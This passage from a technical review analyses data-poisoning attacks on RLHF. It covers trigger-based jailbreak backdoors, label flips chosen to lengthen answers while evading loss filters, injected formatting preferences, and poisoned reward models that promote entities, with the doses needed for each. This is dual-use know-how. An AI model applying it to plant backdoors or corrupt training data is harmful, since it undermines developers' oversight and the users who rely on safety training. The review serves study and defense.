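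At 10%, the 13B policy answered most of the eight triggered prompts with "Sure thing!" or a similar phrase and gave no instructions. A clean reward model scores such agreement as harmful, even though it is useless to an attacker. Without the trigger, the 7B policy answered all eight prompts with only an ellipsis, and the 13B policy did so for seven. The paper attributes these answers to the general brittleness of RLHF. Both policies' average scores on clean prompts stayed high, presumably because an ellipsis is harmless, so the backdoor is well hidden from someone who looks only at scores, though anyone who read the answers would have noticed that something was wrong.

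### Why the policy lags behind the reward model

Accuracy is the same whether a reward model ranks a triggered pair correctly by a score gap of 0.01 or 10, so Rando and Tramèr also plotted each test pair's gap without the trigger against its gap with the trigger. In unpoisoned reward models, the two gaps rise together. As the poisoned share grew, the correlation turned negative and strengthened, so the pairs a model ranked by the widest margins without the trigger became the ones it misranked by the widest margins with it. At low doses, the models already misranked most triggered pairs, but by smaller margins.

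PPO responds to these margins. Suppose the policy has only two possible answers to a triggered prompt, a harmful one with probability $p$ and a refusal. The poisoned reward model scores the harmful answer higher by $g$. Write $p=\sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number that training adjusts. Leaving out the KL penalty, the slope of the expected reward is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=p(1-p)\,g.$$

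With $p=1\%$ and $g=2$, the slope is about 0.02. It falls to 0.002 if the gap shrinks to 0.2, or if the gap stays at 2 but the policy gives the harmful answer only 0.1% of the time. Fast training therefore requires both a wide gap and a policy that sometimes gives the harmful answer.

The example also suggests why the policy curve is so steep. While $p$ is small, following this slope makes $p$ grow at a rate of roughly $g\,p^2$, so growth speeds up as the harmful answer becomes more common. If $p_0$ is the starting probability, $p$ rises sharply after a training time of about $1/(g\,p_0)$. A run of fixed length produces a clear backdoor if it lasts past this point and a policy that looks untouched if it ends earlier, so a modest increase in the dose can make a large difference to the outcome.

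Two theoretical papers prove more general versions of the same point. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied training with policy gradients, the family of methods to which PPO belongs. They measure how widely the scores of the policy's own answers spread, and call this the reward variance. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

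$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3},$$

whatever the reward model's accuracy. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a very slow teacher if it gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. The paper concerns honest reward models, but the theorem applies to any reward, including a poisoned one.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that a prompt contributes almost nothing to training when the sampled answers to it score alike, even if much better answers exist. They extended the proof to PPO and gave reversing an existing behavior as a typical case. A jailbreak backdoor is such a reversal, since the starting policy has learned to refuse. In their experiments, a short round of SFT was the best remedy, and on some datasets SFT on 1% of the inputs recovered 96% of the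 reward that full SFT made possible. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned SFT data may have helped their policies learn the backdoor in a similar way. Sanderson and colleagues got almost no effect from 5% poisoned comparisons when the SFT data was clean.

The number of triggered prompts also matters, because PPO can reward harmful answers to them only when they appear in training. At a share of 0.5%, one pass contains 212 triggered prompts and more than 42,000 others, on which the policy earns reward for staying harmless. Until the policy learns to treat SUDO as a signal, training on the other prompts counteracts training on the 212. At 5%, one prompt in twenty contains the trigger.

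Rando and Tramèr offer this explanation themselves, writing that more poisoned prompts help the policy explore harmful answers and settle on them. They measured the reward models' growing margins directly, but did not test how much the margins and the number of triggered prompts each contributed to the lag. Each increase in the dose changed the reward model, the PPO prompts and the SFT data at once. One could separate these effects by training a policy against the reward model from the 10% run while adding the trigger to only 0.5% of the PPO prompts. Rando and Tramèr also did not report how often their starting policies gave harmful answers when sampled repeatedly.

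Studies of other training methods are consistent with parts of this account. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule computes the reward. They found that repeated sampling brings out harmful answers that safety-trained models rarely give, and that 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training data, were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The DPO runs in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* showed that a gap between preference and behavior can also arise without PPO.

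Rando and Tramèr's other hypothesis is less convincing. They suggest that RLHF resists poison because it already has to tolerate many wrong labels, since human annotators often disagree about harmlessness. But the labels are used to train the reward model, which was corrupted at 0.5% poisoning. PPO doesn't use them, so a tolerance for wrong labels can't explain why it took ten times as much poison to change the policy.

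### What changes the outcome at 3%

Poisoning 3% of the preference data was not enough to create a universal backdoor in the standard 7B set-up. Rando and Tramèr used this percentage to test which other factors could make the attack succeed.

Doubling PPO to two passes at 3% poisoning produced a backdoor, though a weaker one than a single pass at 5%. The authors conclude that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number the policy sees. The counts at first seem to support this conclusion, because two passes at 3% contain more triggered prompts than one pass at 5%.

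| | 3%, two passes | 5%, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts seen in total | 2,552 | 2,127 |
| Different triggered prompts | 1,276 | 2,127 |
| Untriggered prompts per triggered prompt | 32 | 19 |
| 7B reward model, accuracy with trigger | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| Backdoor in the policy | yes, weaker | yes |

But the two runs differ in more than the share of poisoned data. The reward model from the 3% run still ranked 38% of triggered pairs correctly, against 28% in the 5% run, so it more often rewarded a refusal where the attacker wanted compliance. Its margins were probably smaller too. The second pass repeated the same 1,276 prompts, so the policy had fewer different examples to generalize from. It also left the ratio of clean to triggered prompts unchanged. The SFT data contained fewer poisoned examples, which may have made harmful answers rarer at the start. Any of these differences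 could explain the weaker backdoor, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The paper directly measures only the difference in reward models.

The 4% run is evidence against the paper's conclusion. One pass at 4% contained 1,701 triggered prompts and produced no backdoor, although its reward model was more thoroughly reversed than the one from the 3% run. Two passes at 3% contained 50% more triggered prompts and did produce one. The amount of training on triggered prompts evidently also matters, and the 5% threshold holds only for a single pass.

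Poisoning 3% of the dataset also worked when the attacker added the trigger only to conversations about murder. The resulting policy gave harmful answers to most triggered prompts on that topic, but the backdoor carried over poorly to other topics, so this result does not lower the threshold for a universal backdoor. The poisoned share within the topic was also much higher than 3%. Rando and Tramèr trained a reward model with 5% of the dataset poisoned on this topic, so the topic must include at least 2,127 conversations, and the 1,276 poisoned at the 3% rate make up at most 60% of it. They report no such reward model at 10%. If that is because the topic has fewer than 4,253 conversations, the poisoned share within it was at least 30%.

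They also tried an attacker who poisons only the conversations whose two answers differ most in harmfulness, according to a clean reward model. Neither kind of selection helped consistently, as measured by the accuracy of 7B reward models on triggered pairs.

| Poisoned share | Random choice | Most harmful pairs | One topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
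| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |

The authors call the three strategies comparable, which is fair from 4% upward. Random selection worked best at 0.5%, perhaps because the trigger appeared in more varied contexts, but worst at 3%. The authors also tested policies at 3% with both kinds of selection, but report a successful backdoor only for the single topic. The reward model from the random 4% run was reversed as thoroughly as the one from the 3% single-topic run, yet its policy showed no backdoor. The reward model therefore can't fully explain the single-topic success, and concentrating the triggered prompts on one subject probably helped during PPO itself.

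The last variation at 3% added the helpfulness comparisons to both the reward model's training and PPO. The authors suspected that a policy trained only to be harmless might end up refusing every request, which would leave no harmful answers to reinforce. Adding the helpfulness data did not change how well the backdoor generalized. This is evidence against their suspicion, but it doesn't show that the policies sampled harmful answers often enough for PPO to reinforce them.

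### Training without PPO

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models with SFT alone on the datasets with 5% and 10% of the harmlessness comparisons poisoned. Both poisoning rates had produced a backdoor with PPO, but after SFT alone the trigger did not bring out harmful answers on unseen prompts and topics. They conclude that RLHF makes the backdoor universal. In an online summary, they state more flatly that RLHF can enable universal backdoors but SFT cannot.

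The experiment supports a narrower claim about this particular data. After a label flip, SFT imitates the answer that annotators liked less, which need not be harmful. In one pair that Sanderson's team prints, a user asks how to ambush a politician, and the rejected answer, which the flip turns into the preferred one, only says that this is a very serious question. A model that imitates such answers learns little about helping with crimes. A reward model can learn from thousands of pairs to score more harmful answers higher, and PPO can then make the policy more harmful than any single example. When Sanderson's team instead wrote fully compliant answers into the SFT data, SFT alone produced a backdoor that worked on held-out requests.

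The baseline also doesn't show whether poisoned SFT helps PPO learn the backdoor. If the policy gives a harmful answer once in a hundred samples, the average score may not reveal it, but such occasional answers are enough for PPO to start reinforcing them. The authors say in a footnote that their attack also works with clean SFT data, but they give no figures.

### How far the claim of robustness holds

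Rando and Tramèr concluded from the gap between their two curves that RLHF "might be inherently robust" to small amounts of poisoned data. The gap is large and appeared in both model sizes. However, the policy curves for the two sizes are not fully independent, since both relied on 7B reward models, and the paper reports a single run for each size and dose, without error bars. The backdoor failed at 4% and succeeded at 5%, so the threshold in these runs was between 1,701 and 2,127 poisoned comparisons, though it might differ with other random seeds.

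Later models trained in the same way show how much the strength of a backdoor can vary at a fixed dose. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest in which teams searched for hidden triggers in five LLaMA-2 7B policies. The organizers poisoned 25% of the comparisons for each policy, five times the earlier threshold, because they wanted strong backdoors in all of them. A clean reward model gave these average scores:

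| Policy | Without trigger | With trigger | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | −12.09 | 14.87 |
| 2 | 2.56 | −6.12 | 8.68 |
| 3 | 2.00 | −5.62 | 7.62 |
| 4 | 3.33 | −5.11 | 8.44 |
| 5 | 1.88 | −7.44 | 9.32 |

The largest drop is almost twice the smallest. Each policy had its own trigger, so the spread may come partly from the triggers and partly from chance in training. At 25% every policy still had a clear backdoor, but close to the threshold, variation this large could determine whether a run counts as a success.

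The attacker also had a demanding goal, which was to make a single word undo safety training for every kind of harmful request. PPO learns that sort of reversal slowly. The single-topic result shows that a more modest goal needs less poison, so a threshold measured for one kind of behavior is weak evidence that the training method itself is robust.

Another limitation is that the answers in Anthropic's dataset came from models other than LLaMA-2. In a company's own pipeline, annotators would usually compare answers that the developer's model had just written. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their attack might behave differently there. It might well become easier, because the attacker would be rewarding harmful answers that the policy already gives now and then, and the reward model would be trained on the same kind of text it later scores during PPO. An attacker could also try prompts and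 keep those that draw a harmful answer from the model.

Other features of the set-up helped the attacker. Nobody checked the labels, and PPO reused every poisoned prompt. If the PPO prompts had come from another source, none would have contained the trigger. The poisoned SFT data may also have helped. An attack on a real pipeline could therefore need less or more than 5% poisoned data.

The models are small and old by current standards, and their behavior was crude. Even without poisoned data, the 7B policy answered most of the eight printed prompts with "Sorry, what?". PPO has little variation to learn from when a policy gives the same stock reply to nearly every prompt. The lag between the two curves may be smaller or larger in a model that reasons about a request before refusing it.

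Sanderson's team came closest to repeating the experiment, running PPO on the same harmlessness comparisons with four newer models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their result with clean SFT data suggests that PPO can withstand even 5% poisoning. However, they used a stronger KL penalty than in their DPO runs, updated only a small set of added weights during PPO, used an ordinary English sentence as the trigger and took their test requests from a different dataset. The backdoor failed in the smallest model even at 10%. Rando and Tramèr found that size doesn't matter, but they tested only two sizes, and this result casts doubt on whether their finding extends to smaller models.

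In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann applied the original attack to DPO and three related methods, none of which uses PPO. No published experiment appears to have repeated the comparison between 4% and 5% poisoning under PPO with several runs at each rate.

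## Longer answers under PPO: random and selected label flips

Rando and Tramèr's attacker needed PPO to turn refusals into compliance. Making answers longer should be easier, because any policy already writes some answers longer than others. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much label flips alone can lengthen a policy's answers. They targeted length because commercial providers charge by the token, so longer answers cost more. The paper appeared at a conference in 2024 under the title *RLHFPoison*.

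### How the attack chooses its flips

The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues used only the harmlessness labels. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 52,000 clean instruction examples, trained a reward model for two epochs and ran PPO for one epoch on prompts from the same dataset. The poison changed only labels in the reward model's training data so, unlike in the jailbreak experiments, it could affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

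The attack, which the authors call RankPoison, selects comparisons in three steps. It keeps only those in which the longer answer lost, so that every flip gives a longer answer a win. It then scores both answers with a clean reward model and keeps the comparisons with the smallest score gap,

$$\left|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right|,$$

up to a quarter of the whole dataset. This step is the quality filter. The gap equals the amount by which a flip changes the comparison's loss under the clean reward model, so a small gap means that the flip contradicts little of what that model has learned about safety. Finally, the attack ranks the remaining comparisons by how many tokens longer the rejected answer is and flips the labels at the top of the list.

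As a baseline, the authors also flipped labels at random among the comparisons in which the longer answer lost. Unlike the annotation noise that other studies simulate, these "random" flips all favor the longer answer.

### Results at a poisoned share of 5%

At 5%, the attacker flips up to 16,500 labels. Length accuracy in the table is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the longer answer higher. Safety accuracy is the share in which it scores the safer answer higher. An answer counts as harmful if a separate moderation model gives it a probability above 0.5 in any of 14 categories of harm.

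| | Clean labels | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, length accuracy | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model, safety accuracy | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean policy's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Mean clean reward score | 2.54 | 2.26 | 2.69 |

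Random flips lengthened the average answer by 16%, and selected flips by 36%. Selected flips also damaged safety less. Many randomly chosen comparisons pair a short refusal with a long harmful answer, so flipping their labels rewards harm as well as length. The quality filter leaves mostly comparisons between answers that are about equally safe, so flipping their labels mainly rewards length.

The printed examples fit this explanation. When asked how to make a bomb at home, the clean policy refused in 46 tokens, while the poisoned policy refused in 127 and kept repeating that bomb-making is illegal. Many longer answers like this could explain why the mean clean reward score rose slightly even though the share of harmful answers also rose.

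A developer would have had trouble noticing the attack with ordinary quality tests. GPT-4 rated the poisoned policy's answer as more helpful than the clean one on 18% of questions, less helpful on 12% and equally helpful on the rest. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a reference text, was almost the same for both (5.80 and 5.81). GPT-4 also judged 48% of the RankPoison answers to be longer than the clean policy's answers and just as harmless, compared with 32% when the flips were random.

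### The curve from 1% to 20%

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack at four other doses, keeping the quality filter at 25% of the dataset. They plot the results and describe them in words.

| Poisoned share | Part of the filtered comparisons that the attacker flips | Result with RankPoison |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | longer answers on fewer than half of the prompts |
| 3% | 12% | lowest dose that worked |
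| 5% | 20% | longer answers on 73.1% of prompts |
| 10% | 40% | weaker than at 5% |
| 20% | 80% | weaker than at 5% |

The paper attributes the decline above 5% to the quality filter. At 5%, the attacker flips only one-fifth of the filtered comparisons, those with the largest length gaps. At 20%, the attacker has to flip four-fifths of them, including many whose answers differ little in length. This explains why each extra flip adds less, but it doesn't fully explain why the total effect shrinks. The ranking stays the same at every dose, so the flips at 10% include all those at 5%, and each additional flip still gives a longer answer a win. The additional flips may have taught the reward model something other than length, or the decline may partly reflect chance, since the paper gives one result per dose without error bars.

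The failure at 1% rules out a strong effect but not a weak one. An attack counts as successful only if the poisoned model's answer is longer on more than half of the prompts, and ties don't count as longer. In a later experiment where random flips left the mean length at 42 tokens, the poisoned answer was longer on only 43% of prompts. In another, RankPoison lengthened the average answer by 12%, and the poisoned answer was longer on 50% of prompts. A small effect at 1% could therefore leave the figure just under 50% and be counted as a failure.

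The authors stress RLHF's vulnerability in the abstract but conclude in an appendix, as Rando and Tramèr do, that it is robust to low poisoning ratios. Neither team clearly changed the policy at 1%, and the lowest ratios that worked were 3% for longer answers and 5% for the jailbreak backdoor.

The similar numbers probably have different causes. In the jailbreak attack, no clean comparison contradicted the poison, but only a few prompts contained the trigger and the policy had to find harmful answers. In the length attack, the policy can earn reward for a longer answer on every PPO prompt, but a large majority of the reward model's training labels are clean, and many of those favor shorter answers.

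### What changes the result at 5%

The next table shows RankPoison's effect in other versions of the experiment, all with 5% of labels flipped. Changes in length are relative to a clean policy trained and tested the same way.

| Version | Mean length, clean | Mean length, poisoned | Change | Longer answer than the clean policy's | Harmful answers, clean to poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.1 | 85.6 | +36% | 73.1% | 7.4% to 9.9% |
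| No quality filter | 63.1 | 116.1 | +84% | 82.4% | 7.4% to 16.7% |
| Moderation model used for the filter | 63.1 | 90.8 | +44% | 75.7% | 7.4% to 8.3% |
| Developer removes high-loss examples | 63.1 | 76.8 | +22% | 65.3% | 7.4% to 12.0% |
| Answers sampled at temperature 1 | 72.9 | 97.3 | +34% | 70.9% | 7.3% to 10.3% |
| LLaMA-13B | 68.3 | 84.5 | +24% | 73.7% | 4.7% to 5.4% |
| OPT-6.7B | 54.6 | 60.9 | +12% | 50.2% | – |
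| Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons | 42.3 | 55.1 | +30% | 69.1% | 20.8% to 20.4% |

Removing the quality filter more than doubled the gain in length, because the attacker could then flip the comparisons with the largest length gaps in the whole dataset. It also raised the share of harmful answers to 16.7%. The standard curve therefore describes an attacker who gives up some length to stay hidden. An attacker who doesn't mind damaging safety might succeed by poisoning less than 3% of the data, though Wang and colleagues did not report results for smaller amounts without the filter.

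The experiment on Anthropic's data used the same harmlessness comparisons as the jailbreak study. At a 5% dose, random flips had no visible effect on length, with a mean of 42.5 tokens against 42.3 for the clean policy, but they raised the share of harmful answers from 20.8% to 27.8%. Selected flips at the same dose lengthened answers by 30% without making them more harmful. Testing only random flips would therefore have put the threshold for length on this dataset above 5%, even though 5% was enough when the flips were selected.

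Both attacks had less effect on OPT-6.7B, an older open-weight model from Meta, than on LLaMA. RankPoison raised the OPT reward model's length accuracy only from 39.0% to 40.2%. But even with clean labels, 41% of the trained model's answers were harmful, so the small effect may be due more to poor training than to resistance to poison.

Longer PPO training strengthened the attack. With the reward model held fixed, two or three epochs of PPO produced longer answers than one epoch did, and fewer of the answers were harmful. A second epoch also made the jailbreak backdoor more effective. So in both studies, the amount of poisoned data needed depends on how long the developer trains against the corrupted reward model's scores.

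The developer's defense in the table tries to remove wrong labels by deleting the 5% of comparisons with the highest training loss. RankPoison avoids the flips this would catch. Under the clean reward model, flipping a comparison with a score gap of 3 produces a loss of 3.05, while flipping one with a gap of 0.2 produces a loss of 0.80, barely above the 0.69 of a tie. The defense reduced the gain in length by about 40% but left more harmful answers than the attack alone, perhaps because it also deleted difficult comparisons with correct labels.

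#### A common word as the trigger

Wang and colleagues also tried to lengthen only the answers to questions that begin with "How". They flipped labels only on comparisons with such questions and narrowed the quality filter from 25% to 10% of the dataset.

| | Reward model, length accuracy | Mean length | Longer answer than the clean policy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "How", clean | 32.9% | 65.3 | – |
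| With "How", random flips | 58.6% | 67.1 | 45.9% |
| With "How", RankPoison | 64.8% | 80.8 | 70.2% |
| Without "How", clean | 43.6% | 62.3 | – |
| Without "How", random flips | 44.0% | 61.3 | 37.6% |
| Without "How", RankPoison | 44.3% | 71.1 | 54.4% |

"How" questions make up less than 25% of the dataset, so flipping 5% of all labels means flipping more than 20% of the labels on these questions. Unlike the made-up trigger in the jailbreak study, "how" also appears in many clean comparisons that contradict the poisoned ones.

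RankPoison nearly doubled the reward model's length accuracy on "How" questions and hardly changed it on other questions. The effect was less specific in the policy, whose answers grew by 24% with the trigger and by 14% without it. A policy that learns to add sentences to its refusals for one type of question may do the same for others. Random flips reversed the reward model's preference on "How" questions but lengthened the policy's answers by less than two tokens on average, a lag similar to the one in the jailbreak experiments.

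### Why the most length-biased reward model did not give the longest answers

The poisoned reward model was also trained for one, two or three epochs, and each version was then used for one epoch of PPO. The version trained for one epoch had the highest length accuracy, but PPO with it led to the shortest answers, while the version trained for two epochs led to the longest.

As in the jailbreak experiments, accuracy doesn't measure the size of the score gaps, which affects PPO. A reward model with little training may rank the longer answer first in many comparisons but by tiny margins, while one with more training may do so somewhat less often but by margins wide enough to change the policy. Length accuracy is also measured on answers in the dataset, whereas PPO uses the scores of the policy's own answers. If these are mostly refusals, the effect of PPO on length depends on whether the reward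 model scores long refusals higher than short ones. Wang and colleagues did not report these margins or scores, so this explanation remains untested.

Other results in the paper also show that length accuracy is a poor predictor of answer length. Removing the quality filter raised length accuracy only from 50.2% to 51.7%, but lengthened the average answer by another 30 tokens. An appendix to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a theoretical argument for the same conclusion. One can calculate how a label flip shifts the gradient of the reward model's loss, but the flip's effect on the final policy also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the kinds of policies the model can represent.

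### Why length and style may be easy targets

The clean reward model preferred the longer answer in 41.5% of test comparisons, probably because a safe answer is often a short refusal. RankPoison raised this figure to 50.2%, so the poisoned reward model lost the overall preference for short answers without gaining one for long answers. Flipping 5% of the training labels changed the model's ranking in at least 8.7% of test comparisons. This is plausible when the preference between long and short answers is nearly balanced, because a small shift in score then reverses many close decisions.

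Whether preferred answers are longer than rejected ones, and by how much, varies between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940 in the comparisons it examined. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found a clearer lean toward length in several datasets that cover general requests. In comparisons by users of the website LMSYS Chatbot Arena, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes that reward models and other preference models often favor long answers even when the extra text adds no information, and suggests that they learn this from correlations in their training data. An attacker who wants longer answers would be strengthening an existing preference on data that already favors length, but has to work against one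 on harmlessness data.

Length is also easy for PPO to change. A policy's sampled answers nearly always differ in length, so the reward model can reward the longer ones from the start of training. The policy can add another sentence to a refusal without learning anything new.

A feature that few answers contain can be even easier to increase by flipping labels. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in favor of answers with more exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the policy's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. Most answers presumably contain no exclamation marks, so few comparisons differ in how many they have, and the flipped comparisons could be a large share of those that do.

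Zhang and colleagues measured how the effect of poisoning varied with the amount of poisoned data for two other rare features, bold text and lists. They removed all examples of the feature from a dataset of 71,600 comparisons, then added pairs in which only the preferred answer contained it. They tested the reward model on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. The counts below assume that the percentages refer to the 71,600 comparisons.

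| Injected pairs relative to the original dataset | Approximate count | Prefers the answer with bold text | Prefers the answer with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | – | 79.5% |

About 100 pairs were enough to give the reward model a clear preference for lists, and about 500 were enough for bold text. Both amounts are far below 3%, but the clean data contained no comparisons that could contradict the injected ones. The situation is similar when only the attacker uses a trigger.

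The evidence that the policy followed the reward model is weaker. Zhang's team ran PPO against a reward model trained with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. The share of answers with bold text rose from 0.4% to 22.7%, and the share with lists rose from 27% to 47%. However, another team's PPO model, trained from the same starting point without the injected pairs, used bold text in 8% of its answers and lists in 57%. Lists evidently become common without poison, so only the increase in bold text points to the attack. The two teams' reward models also differed in their other training data.

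Poisoned fine-tuning examples can change length more directly than preference labels can, because the policy imitates their text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, planted a backdoor with a trigger that makes a model write a long summary when the user asks for a short one. They poisoned 2% of the examples that ask for a short summary, or about 1% of all the fine-tuning examples. When the trigger was present, summaries became 6.2 to 7.3 times as long on legal documents and 1.6 to 2.3 times as long on news articles. This gap roughly matches the training data, where long summaries were about five times the length of short ones for legal documents and about three times for news. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a single poisoned fine-tuning example can make a model produce extremely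 long output. Neither result shows how much of the poison's effect would carry through a reward model and PPO.

### Fewer flips, and an attacker who can see everything

RankPoison ranks comparisons by a rule of thumb, so the doses it needs are not the smallest possible. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, worked out how to replace a set of flips with a smaller one that should have the same effect. Suppose the reward model has fixed features and trains only their weights. Let $v_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, $\Delta_i$ the difference between their scores and $\theta_i$ the probability that the label favors the first answer. At the minimum of the loss,

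$$\sum_i \theta_i v_i=\sum_i \sigma(\Delta_i)\,v_i .$$

The labels affect the reward model only through the sum on the left, so any two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same model. The attacker can therefore use linear programming to look for the set that needs the fewest flips. A large dataset offers many label sets with the same sum, because it has far more comparisons than features that have to match. In synthetic tests, this search reduced the number of flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

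Kusaka's team applied this method to RankPoison at 5% and trained three language models with DPO. They used a 73,907-comparison version of PKU-SafeRLHF and 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset. The table gives the average increase in answer length, calculated separately for each prompt.

| Dataset and model | 5% flipped | After reducing the flips | Flips saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | +44% | +40% | 13% |
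| PKU-SafeRLHF, LLaMA-2-7B | +29% | +29% | 11% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, LLaMA-2-13B | +25% | +37% | 8% |
| Anthropic, Phi-3.5-mini | +55% | +27% | 30% |
| Anthropic, LLaMA-2-7B | +108% | +87% | 30% |
| Anthropic, LLaMA-2-13B | +163% | +127% | 20% |

The attack still lengthened answers in all six cases with only 3.5% to 4.6% of labels flipped. But it became weaker on Anthropic's data, so the smaller sets were not full replacements. DPO changes the model's features during training, which the theory doesn't allow for. The results are also noisy, with a standard error of 55 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B on Anthropic's data before the reduction. The figures are not directly comparable with those for PPO, because an average of per-prompt increases can be much larger than the increase in mean length. An answer that grows from 5 tokens to 50, for example, counts as +900%.

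Labels can also be selected for flipping by criteria other than length. *SAFER* (2025) used features found inside a reward model to choose which labels to flip, at rates from 0.5% to 5%. These flips made the reward model worse at judging safety but largely preserved its ability to judge ordinary chat. Flips chosen by reward score damaged both abilities. The experiment tested reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but no policies trained against them.

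Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the whole dataset, which they describe as a worst case. This fits someone who alters a public dataset and uploads it again, but an annotator normally sees only an assigned batch. If an annotator labels a random 10% of the comparisons, only about 2.5% of all comparisons will be in that batch and pass the quality filter, because the filter accepts a quarter of the dataset. Flipping all of them would still fall short of the 3% that worked. To reach 5%, the annotator would have to label at least 20% of the dataset. At 20%, they would have to flip every comparison that passes the filter and could not choose only those with the largest length gaps.

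The attacker doesn't need the developer's clean reward model, however. The attack worked about as well when a public moderation model judged which answers were similarly safe.

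## Best-of-N selection and training with a poisoned reward model

PPO is slow to reinforce an answer that the policy seldom writes. Best-of-N training can be faster, because one suitable answer among many samples is enough if the reward model selects it. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested best-of-N training with a poisoned reward model. With 1% and 4.6% poisoned preference data, their attack met its success criterion in 18 of 24 cases. In nine of these, more than 95% of answers mentioned the attacker's chosen entity in the chosen tone.

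### How the experiment worked

The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, and the reward models were 3-billion-parameter models from the same family. The comparisons came from two public datasets: the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset ("HH" below), with 43,835 comparisons, and Stanford Human Preferences ("SHP"), with 348,718 comparisons on 38,984 prompts.

Each of the 24 cases combines one of these datasets with one of six entities (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) and a positive or negative tone. PaLM 2, another Google model, rewrote the original preferred answers to mention the entity. In one example, a user asks how to avoid facial wrinkles, and the rewritten answer adds that Coca Cola has been preventing thirst for over 130 years.

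| Poison added | HH | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer preferred to the original rejected answer | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attacker's answer preferred to a mention in the wrong tone | 500 | 750 |
| Original rejected answer preferred to a mention in the wrong tone | 500 | 750 |
| All injected pairs, relative to the original comparisons | 2,000 (4.6%) | 3,500 (1%) |
| Attacker's answers in the SFT data, relative to the original examples | 1,000 (2.3%) | 2,000 (5.1%) |

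The attack therefore reached the policy through both the SFT examples and the reward model's selections in the three rounds of training.

### What the reward models learned

The main test paired the attacker's answer with the answer that annotators had originally preferred. This pairing was not in the reward models' training data, where the poisoned pairs only ranked the attacker's answer above rejected answers and answers that mentioned the entity in the wrong tone. The table shows how often the reward models scored the attacker's answer higher, averaged over the six entities.

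| | HH, positive | HH, negative | SHP, positive | SHP, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reward model | 30.5% | 13.9% | 62.1% | 67.4% |
| Poisoned reward models | 95.2% | 80.4% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| Poisoned, with a similar entity swapped in | 76.2% | 51.3% | 74.9% | 75.9% |

On clean comparisons, accuracy stayed at about 72% on HH and 73% on SHP, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poison.

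The poison changed the HH reward models much more than the SHP ones. On SHP, even the clean reward model preferred PaLM 2's rewritten answers to the original ones in almost two-thirds of pairs. When the researchers replaced the entity with another, such as Coca Cola with Pepsi or Shell with BP, the preference weakened but did not disappear (third row), so the reward models had learned to favor more than the entity's name. Length may explain part of the result on HH, where a rule that always picks the longer answer would have chosen the attacker's negative answer in 75% of pairs, close to the 80.4% in the table.

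### From the reward model to the policy

The next table lists all 24 cases, ordered by how often the target answer (the entity in the chosen tone) appeared after SFT. The second column shows how often the poisoned reward model preferred the attacker's answer to the originally preferred answer. The remaining figures are percentages of answers on held-out prompts.

| Case | Reward model | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Success |
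|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Shell, positive | 88.0 | 31.1 | 84.6 | 91.4 | 93.4 | yes |
| SHP, Pfizer, positive | 94.6 | 29.8 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 | yes |
| SHP, Antifa, positive | 91.1 | 24.4 | 88.6 | 99.0 | 99.7 | yes |
| SHP, Planned Parenthood, positive | 87.7 | 18.9 | 85.0 | 94.3 | 96.3 | yes |
| HH, Shell, positive | 95.3 | 13.9 | 71.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | yes |
| SHP, Antifa, negative | 92.6 | 13.3 | 23.8 | 26.7 | 38.9 | yes |
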